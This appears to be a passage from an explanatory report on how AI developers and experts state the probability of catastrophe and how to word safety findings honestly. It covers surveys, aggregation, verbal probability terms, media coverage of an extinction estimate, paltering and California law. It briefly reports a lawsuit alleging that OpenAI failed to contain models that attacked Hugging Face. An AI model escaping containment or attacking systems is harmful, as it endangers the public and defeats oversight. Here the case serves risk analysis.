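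Trial results will probably continue to lag behind the newest models. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on each new model. Even then, the latest trial would often cover models that most people had stopped using. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title, so journalists can easily find the date if they want to include it in a headline.

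## Stating the probability of catastrophe when experts disagree widely

An uplift trial produces a count, such as four successes among 77 novices. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from a count like this, because there are no past cases and the systems that worry researchers most don't exist yet. An expert's estimate of 10% is a judgement, and equally well-informed colleagues may put the probability a hundred times lower or several times higher.

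### What the figure expresses

Risk scientists call an expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe a subjective probability. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, describe subjective probability as an expression of an assessor's uncertainty, based on the evidence they have. Comparisons with games of chance make it more concrete. An expert who gives catastrophe a 10% probability thinks it is about as likely as rolling a 1 on a ten-sided die.

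People who can't settle on one figure can give a range. Wilson and colleagues describe an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. The evaluator thinks inaccurate information is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

Experts often estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Suppose one expert estimates a 60% chance that companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years, a 40% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone. The result is 12%. A colleague who halves each of those figures gets 1.5%, so moderate disagreements about the steps can produce a large disagreement about the result.

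A single figure can also hide how unsure one expert is. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the distribution of risk around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Suppose a catastrophe requires two separate things to go wrong, and an expert thinks each has a chance of either 10% or 90% but has no idea which. The overall probability is 25%, but the risk is 81% in one of the four equally likely cases and 9% or less in the other three. The expert should therefore say "25%" while thinking the risk is probably much lower, though possibly much higher.

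### Why estimates are hard to compare

Many people call these estimates "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts don't say what period their estimate covers, and that "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly.

The probability experts give can vary greatly with the outcome they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median for 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable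 assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own over several rounds. The question, published by MIT FutureTech, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm that a given risk might cause between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

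On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and organisations added no new AI safeguards, and a 12% chance if both made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers is still a common reference point. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes its question about the probability, with no time limit, that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose users in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction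 by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period and assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No period given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | By 2030, no new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
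| Delphi experts, 2025 | The same | By 2030, pragmatic safeguards | Mean 12% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Over 10% of the world's population dies | By 2030, slow AI progress | Median 0.08% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | The same | By 2030, rapid AI progress | Median 1% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | The same | By 2100, rapid AI progress | Median 10% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |

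The 21.5% and 0.08% estimates both concern catastrophes by 2030, but they don't contradict each other. A disaster that costs $100 billion counts as a catastrophe in the first estimate, while the second requires more than 800 million deaths. The first is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the second is a median.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. When researchers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most, and the new version also asked about "unimpeded" AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk, including their own panel, may be unusually concerned about it. They also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people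 with a strong record of accurate predictions.

### How much experts disagree

Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the low estimate and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the high one. Its survey found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. This may explain some of the disagreement, but people who know those ideas well also disagree.

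Even one expert can give very different figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, as saying that he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years if he were advising governments. On another occasion, he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. The two figures refer to different outcomes and periods, and someone advising a government may also give more weight to other experts' views.

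Surveys often report much less about disagreement than about the average. The Delphi study gives a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around its average estimate of 21.5%. This interval shows how precisely the study measured the average view, but readers could easily take it for the range of expert opinion or for limits on the real risk. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, separates two kinds of uncertainty that a published median doesn't show. Across all the panel's questions, differences between experts explained about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the other half.

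The summary of a survey can also change the meaning of the experts' answers. The headline on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study's public page, is that 18 of 24 types of AI risk "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. The sentence below more accurately attributes this estimate to the experts' judgement. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues write that the figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

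The experts did not estimate the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe, though a reader might also try to calculate it. If each risk had a 10% chance, the combined probability would be about 85% if the risks were unrelated, but could be as low as 10% if they all tended to happen together.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a mistake of this kind in 2025. It had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute changed the wording after criticism. An expert can expect 23% of a panel to choose a scenario without believing that the scenario has a 23% chance of happening.

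The format of a question can also affect the answer. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a discussion of an earlier forecasting tournament, a member of the research team said they were surprised by how much the public's answers changed when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. The researcher expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already formed considered views.

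### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, one expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe made the news. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to make it reliably do what people intend.

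Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was "low", as Anthropic's latest risk report said. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* explained that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. According to Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, this clarification came in a later post, so people who shared only the first post passed on the 10% figure without it.

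CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left both the ten-year period and the "low" rating out of its headline and summary. The headline also combines "chance" with "could", and a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is, read literally, a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will. This ambiguity came partly from Hubinger's post, where he wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and then gave a probability for "it". Most readers, including Axios, took him to mean the probability of extinction.

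Other outlets changed different details. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), a story on a San Francisco news site, kept the ten-year timeframe and mentioned that current risks are low. But it changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not part of Hubinger's estimate. The summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* attributed to Hubinger's company the belief that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger had written "we" about the possibility but "I personally" about the number and the decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) replaced the estimate with a "non-zero chance", which could also mean one in a billion.

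A week later, the headline and summary of TIME's *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) focused on growing alarm in the industry and whether companies and governments would act, and gave no probability. This avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from "alarm" whether researchers fear a 1% chance of catastrophe or a 50% chance.

People outside the AI companies heard the 10% figure as a safety alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It compares the estimate to Boeing's head of safety saying before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison correctly places the danger in future aircraft, not the one on the runway. But it is less apt because aviation experts can check their estimates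 against millions of past flights.

### How "low" and "more than 10%" can both be true

Anthropic's rating and Hubinger's estimate concern different systems and periods. The August risk report rated the catastrophic risk from models that the company had by mid-July 2026. Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction over the next ten years, mainly from systems that nobody has built. He had also helped assess the company's existing models, as an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from models in the summer of 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible".

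Both statements could be correct. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. Over ten years the total is about 10%, and about three-quarters of that falls in the last two years. For the first few years, a company could truthfully rate the current risk as low in every report.

The "low" rating helps people decide whether to worry about a model in use today. Hubinger's warning is about future systems, so neither disproves the other. A legislator planning for the next decade also needs an estimate of the risk from future systems, which a risk report about current models doesn't provide.

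Some warnings also depend on an assumption about what companies and governments will do. In a November interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nothing slows AI development. He is estimating whether AI will be capable of this, not whether it will do it. If companies slowed down and no such system appeared, that would not show that he was wrong.

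### Words without numbers

A company can avoid giving a number by using a verbal probability such as "low" or "unlikely", but people read such words very differently. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that he and his colleagues had agreed in 1951 to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

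The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, tried to make its probability terms clear by defining them numerically. "Unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how the public interpreted these terms. Participants read sentences from one of the panel's reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Their answers varied widely and were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they tended to see "very unlikely" events as more probable than the panel meant. Interpretations also varied with participants' political and environmental views.

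When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, readers agreed with one another more, distinguished the terms better and interpreted them more closely to their official meanings. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014. Printing the range in the sentence helped more than providing a separate table of definitions.

One reader may take "low" in Anthropic's risk ratings to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. The climate research suggests that defining the word elsewhere in a long report won't help many readers unless the number also appears beside the word. The climate panel's scale would also be too coarse for rating catastrophic risks. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%, so a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe would get the same label as a 1-in-a-million chance.

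### Combining five estimates

When several experts give different probabilities, a report may combine them into one figure. Suppose five experts put the chance of a particular catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean, their total divided by five, is 13.2%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is about 3%.

A company that wanted to reassure people could truthfully report 3%, and a campaigner could truthfully report 13%. The methods respond differently to extreme answers:

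| Five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Highest estimate raised to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Lowest estimate cut to 0.001% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.2% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert. In the original example it is higher than four of the five estimates. The geometric mean gives much more weight to the most confident sceptic, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. Neither expert has much effect on the median, which protects it from careless extreme answers but also means it does not reflect well-founded alarm from a minority.

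The best choice depends on the purpose. If exactly one of the five estimates is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct probability to use in a decision. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks. The geometric mean makes sense if experts tend to be off by a factor rather than by a number of percentage points, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

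A single figure such as the median doesn't show how widely experts disagree. Five experts who answer 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% can have the same median as five whose highest estimate is 500 times their lowest. A short report could list all five answers. A report on a larger survey could give the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and the share of experts whose estimates are above a level that matters for policy, such as 10%.

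In the 2023 survey, as in the example, a minority of very high answers raised the mean, which was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. A journalist who writes that "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" has reported the mean correctly, but at least half of the researchers who answered put the risk at 5% or lower.

### Whether to publish a number

Stating probabilities as numbers lets readers compare them. With words alone, readers can't tell whether one company's "low" is higher than another's "very low". Numbers also let outsiders check an estimate against a risk limit, which they can't do with a verbal rating. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

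Forecasters can also learn from giving numbers, because numerical forecasts can be scored once the result is known. A common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If that happens, someone who said 80% will score 0.04 and someone who said 20% will score 0.64.

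Scoring a forecast requires a precise question. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension, because the models were already public.

Accuracy scores are of little use for judging forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives the next ten years, that result will favour an expert who gave a 0.1% chance of extinction in that period over one who gave 10%, but only by a factor of 1.11 (99.9% divided by 90%). If humanity does not survive, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. The best available check is how well the same experts predict smaller and more frequent events, but skill at those may not carry over to extinction.

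The main argument against publishing numbers is that readers may think they reflect knowledge that nobody has. "21.5%" looks like a measurement, and readers may assume that someone can distinguish it from 15%. Numbers are also easy to quote without their conditions, as the coverage of Hubinger's estimate shows. A developer might reasonably worry that a rough guess will appear in headlines for years.

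Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve these problems. "Low" is also a judgement about probability, but without a number it is harder to see what the judgement is or to show that it was wrong. "Non-zero" is even harder to prove wrong and gives readers almost no information. It is better to publish a rounded range, along with the outcome and period it covers and the assumptions it makes about policy. If the people who know the evidence best cannot agree on a range, they can publish their separate estimates.

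### How strong the underlying knowledge is

Two equal probabilities can rest on very different knowledge. The chance of a ball landing on a particular number on an American roulette wheel is 1 in 38, or about 2.6%, and watching another thousand spins would not change that estimate much. An expert may also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.6%, but a single surprising experiment could reasonably move that estimate to 10% or 0.5%.

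For this reason, risk scientists recommend pairing a probability with a statement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus that this is more informative and trustworthy than pairing it with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. They point to criteria that the risk researchers Flage and Aven proposed in 2009 for rating knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. Knowledge is weak if, for example, it relies on greatly simplified assumptions, reliable data are missing, experts disagree or nobody understands the processes involved well.

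By these criteria, nearly every estimate of human extinction from AI rests on weak knowledge, but that label would still distinguish these estimates from those for other AI risks. Saeri and colleagues observe that past cases of cybercrime can partly anchor a probability, while misalignment and dangerous capabilities have no such history. A report that gave cybercrime and misalignment risks the same 10% probability could rate the knowledge behind the first as moderate and behind the second as weak.

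For an estimate like Hubinger's, a statement of this kind might read as follows. The figures are invented:

> We put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036 between 1% and 20%, if companies continue at their present pace. Our knowledge is weak because the systems that worry us most do not exist yet and experts who have studied the question disagree. New evidence could raise or lower our estimate a lot.

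The last sentence matters because readers may take "weak" as a reason to ignore the danger. Weak knowledge makes an estimate less stable but doesn't lower it. The label also doesn't measure how careful the assessors were. Wilson and colleagues note that a sound assessment with little data may rest on weak knowledge and still be better than one with more data and hidden assumptions.

The label may also make people trust the estimate less, as it did in the experiments with charts about eye protection. Wilson and colleagues propose a standard report card for AI risks that would include the strength of knowledge, but they say researchers still need to test whether it helps the people who would use it.

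## What honesty requires of the wording

A safety report can be true in every sentence and still leave readers with a false belief if the developer doesn't mention how weak its knowledge is. Whether that makes the report dishonest depends on what writers owe their readers beyond true sentences.

### What readers infer from true sentences

People usually infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating by saying what is relevant, in enough detail and with grounds for it. They work out what else must be true for the remark to make sense. Grice called this unstated meaning an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his regular attendance. Readers conclude that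 the student is bad at philosophy, although the professor never says so.

"We found no evidence of danger" works in the same way. Readers assume the developer mentions the search because it helps show whether the model is dangerous. It can do that only if it could have found the danger, so readers conclude that it could. If one tester spent two days with one prompt, that conclusion may well be wrong, even though the sentence is true. The developer could add "but our test would probably have missed it" without contradicting itself, so the reassurance comes from the reader's inference, not the literal meaning.

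"We could not rule out" can make a danger sound more likely than the findings support. Nobody can rule out every remote danger, so readers assume that a developer who mentions one has a particular reason to suspect it.

Risk labels can also suggest more than they state. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI rated the persuasive ability of its model GPT-4o "Medium". The model's voice mode had scored low, and its text mode had only "marginally" crossed the line from low to medium. OpenAI explained this below the rating, but someone who saw only the word "Medium" would probably imagine a model well above that line.

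Grice assumed that readers expect writers to be cooperative. People who distrust AI companies may read "no evidence" as evasive, just as some readers of the German health leaflets suspected a hidden agenda. So the same true sentence can reassure one reader too much and alarm another.

### Misleading people with the truth

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of President Bill Clinton, who said in 1998 that there "is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made his statement true.

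In their main experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned to develop the land commercially, which made it much more valuable. When the owner asked about this, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, for example by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards, the owners learned the buyer's real plan.

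| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty out of 7, once owners knew the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true but misleading answer deceived people almost as well as the lie. Honesty ratings did not differ significantly between buyers who paltered (misled with true statements) and buyers who lied, but the data are consistent with a gap of up to about 1.5 points, so paltering may damage a reputation less than lying does. After a similar online experiment with 155 people, Rogers and colleagues wrote that participants regarded the two kinds of buyer as "equally unethical", but a non-significant difference does not show that the ratings were equal.

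People are more comfortable with paltering when they do it themselves. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Among people given a choice between the truth and a lie, 55% lied, while 71% of those given a choice between the truth and a palter about how smoothly the car drove chose the palter, even though it was less likely to earn them a bonus than the lie was. Later experiments found that people who paltered judged their behaviour more ethical than the people they misled did. Participants also thought paltering was worse when it answered a direct question.

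One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors report who collected the data, suggests that the experiments described here are unaffected. Three of the four co-authors said she was involved in collecting data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth did not know.

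Unlike negotiators who palter, a developer's staff may mislead people unintentionally, without noticing how a sentence will sound to outsiders. But the experiments suggest that writers are poor judges of their own true but misleading sentences, and that the setting matters. A legislator who asks whether a model is dangerous, and is told only that a test found no evidence of danger, has good reason to feel deceived if the test was weak.

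### A narrow duty and a wide one

On a narrow account of honesty, writers must not say anything they believe is false, and readers are responsible for their own inferences. On a wider account, writers must also take reasonable steps to prevent misreadings they can predict.

The narrow duty is easier to check, because anyone with the test records can compare each sentence with them. Writers can also meet it, whereas they cannot foresee every misreading, and a notice written to prevent them all would be too long to read.

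The wide duty better fits the reason for being honest. Lying is wrong largely because it gives people false beliefs that they then act on, and in the land sale a true sentence did this almost as well as a lie would have. Readers of a safety report are in a worse position than the landowners because they usually can't ask follow-up questions. The developer knows how thorough its search was and can often correct the most likely misreading in one sentence.

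Writers have to decide which readings are mistakes, and their own opinions can shape that decision. A developer that thinks its model is safe will add reassurance to prevent alarm, while a critic who thinks the model is dangerous will add warnings to prevent calm, and each may sincerely believe they are preventing an error. METR's worry that its headline would make people think AI tools were useless depended partly on its own view of what the tools could do. The narrow duty at least doesn't encourage writers to steer readers towards a conclusion.

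Writers can limit this problem by correcting only mistakes about the evidence. For example, a writer can correct a reader about whether a test would have caught a model that succeeds once in ten attempts without promoting an opinion, because the answer is mostly arithmetic. Whether society should accept the remaining risk is a matter of judgement, so writers should either leave readers to decide or make clear that they are giving their own view. The distinction isn't always sharp, since someone has to judge how closely a practice task resembles a real attack. But the narrow duty also lets opinion in, because a developer can select whichever true sentences suit it.

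A statement can satisfy the narrow duty but fail the wide one by falsely reassuring or alarming readers. "We found no evidence of danger" is falsely reassuring after two days of testing with one prompt, because the developer can predict that readers will assume a serious search. "We could not rule out danger" is falsely alarming after eight weeks of thorough testing if the developer leaves out that the tests made the danger much less likely. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer is an error under either duty because it made the company's summary false.

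Wrongly trusting a dangerous model could lead to deaths, so some people may find a false alarm easier to excuse than false reassurance. That danger is a good argument for strong safeguards, but not for exaggerating the evidence. A developer can apply strict safeguards to a model and still say that it is probably harmless.

### What California law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, appears to go further than the narrow duty. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) forbids developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage it. Because the ban covers misleading statements, a developer could presumably violate it with a true statement that misleads.

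The law exempts statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that knew its readers would misunderstand would have trouble claiming this exemption, but the law doesn't define "misleading", so courts would have to decide what the word covers. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

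A rule like this could encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk. SB 53 partly prevents that by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, though it doesn't make them discuss the subject in interviews.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states that had enacted laws of this kind. SB 53 may still change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a tougher version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws.

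California can also use laws other than SB 53 against misleading assurances. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that it had sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly misleading and endangering the public. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments but failed to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face. The complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

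### One finding written three ways

Suppose a developer tests whether an invented system, Model K, can take over a small company's computer network without human help. The model fails all 60 attempts, each on a different practice network. By the rule of three, this result excludes a success rate above about 5% under the same conditions, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The developer could report the result reassuringly:

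> Model K failed in all 60 of our tests. We found no evidence that it can carry out cyberattacks on its own.

It could also report the result alarmingly:

> We cannot rule out that Model K can take over a company's computer network without human help. It could succeed as often as once in every 20 attempts.

Both versions are true. The reassuring one suggests that 60 failures are conclusive, and it extends the conclusion from one kind of attack to cyberattacks in general. The alarming one leaves out the failures and gives only the highest success rate that fits the data, which readers may take for the developer's best estimate.

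A fuller version would prevent the likeliest misreadings in both directions:

> We tested whether Model K can take over a small company's computer network without human help. It failed in all 60 attempts, each on a different practice network. Four security specialists spent three weeks trying to get its best performance. They gave it hacking tools and used a version that does not refuse such requests, but did not give it extra training for the task. If the model succeeded more than about 1 time in 20 under these conditions, we would very probably (at least a 95% chance) have seen a success. It might still succeed more rarely than that, or more often after extra training, and an attacker could try many times. However, our practice networks had no staff defending them, so real ones may be harder to take over. We are releasing the model with a system that blocks accounts that repeatedly attempt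 such attacks. We will also run 300 more tests on a version with extra training and publish the results within three months. If it succeeds even once, we will limit its help with hacking to security firms we have checked.

The first sentence names the exact task so that readers don't apply the result to every kind of attack. The number of networks shows that the 60 attempts weren't repeats of a few tasks, which would have made the result much weaker.

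The notice also makes clear that the tested version does not refuse hacking requests. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) points out that if a developer emphasises only results with safeguards in place, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. Meta's report on its model Muse Spark avoids this. According to Samadi, it stated that the model's chemical and biological abilities were probably high-risk before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with them in place.

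The sentence about 1 time in 20 describes what the testers would have seen if the success rate were higher, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%. The wording also omits "between 0% and 5%" because readers might guess the midpoint, 2.5%, and nothing in this result makes that the best estimate.

The warning about rarer successes matters because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would have about a 55% chance of failing all 60 tests, yet an attacker who used it 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The sentence about undefended networks, by contrast, is a reason to think the risk is lower. The developer includes both because either could change a reader's conclusion.

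The tests did not rule out a low success rate, which matters most when an attacker can keep trying, so the developer blocks repeated attempts. A reader who knows that attackers could get around this by using many accounts can now challenge the decision. If the true success rate is 1 in 100, the 300 further tests would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and the developer has committed in advance to what it will do if that happens.

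### Which choices have experimental support

Experiments support some of these choices. *How to Communicate Science to the Public?* (König, Altenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 171 publications on written science communication and made a recommendation only if at least two independent studies supported it and few or none contradicted it. Most of the studies had some risk of bias, often because the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

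| Part of the notice | Support from experiments | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers looked for | Plain words make readers feel that they understand better, but don't consistently improve their knowledge (König and colleagues) | Naming the exact task |
| How hard they looked | People find a negative result more convincing when more tests support it (Oaksford and Hahn) | Naming the method they didn't try |
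| What the result excludes | Numbers may improve factual knowledge (König and colleagues), and a number beside a probability word makes readers interpret it more consistently (Budescu and colleagues) | Describing what the testers would have seen |
| What it leaves open | In the American glasses trial, plain words about uncertainty helped more readers see that not enough was known (Holst and colleagues) | Giving limits that point in both directions |
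| What the developer decided | No direct test, though some readers of health leaflets asked what they should do (Hirschberg and colleagues) | Linking the decision to the remaining danger |
| What would change the decision | None | Committing to a result in advance |

Most of these experiments concerned health or climate messages, and they don't show that the six parts work well together. In the glasses trials, adding a margin of error made plain words less effective. König and colleagues also advise writers not to emphasise caveats that barely affect a study's conclusions. The fuller notice may therefore contain too much, and the developer should test it on readers before relying on it.

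### How the three views would edit it

Someone who wants developers to announce precautions would cut most of the detail about testing and keep the decision, the result that would change it and the danger that remains possible. But they should also keep the 60 failures, or readers won't know whether the tests made the danger seem more or less likely.

A supporter of short judgements would have to add the developer's view of how likely the danger is, because the notice doesn't include it. They might write, "Model K probably can't take over a small company's network by itself, but our tests could have missed an ability that works less than once in 20 attempts." This version leaves out the effort, the decision and the plan for further tests. Its "probably" also needs evidence beyond the 60 attempts, such as the mistakes the specialists saw the model make. Samadi notes that readers may remember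 a risk label and forget the method behind it, which is another reason to keep the judgement and its main limit in one sentence.

Those who want developers to publish the evidence would keep the whole notice as a summary. They would add the prompts, the designs of the practice networks and the records of all 60 attempts, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. They would also want the developer to separate its decision from the results, so readers could accept the results and still reject the decision.

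### Testing the wording on readers

Before publishing, the developer could randomly give non-experts one of the three versions and ask them questions that the test records can answer:

| Question about the same test conditions | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model succeed in half of its attempts? | Almost certainly not | Too much alarm |
| Could it succeed once in 100 attempts? | Yes, possibly | Too much reassurance |
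| Did the testers see it take over a network? | No | Too much alarm |
| Did the testers try everything that might improve its performance? | No | Too much reassurance |

These questions measure what readers understand, not how worried they are, so the developer can't pass the test just by calming people down. Asking readers which version they prefer would be a poor substitute, as the glasses trials showed.

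Another group could read a version of the fuller notice that describes a much weaker test, such as one person making six attempts in two days. Six failures exclude only success rates above about 39%. If this group is as confident as the readers who learned about 60 attempts, the wording doesn't convey how strong the evidence is. The developer could also ask readers to write a headline for the notice, then count how many headlines mention that rarer successes are still possible.

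The developer should decide beforehand how many wrong answers would make it rewrite the notice. With 200 readers per version, a measured error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A smaller trial can still catch serious problems, but it can't show that the wording is clear to nearly everyone.
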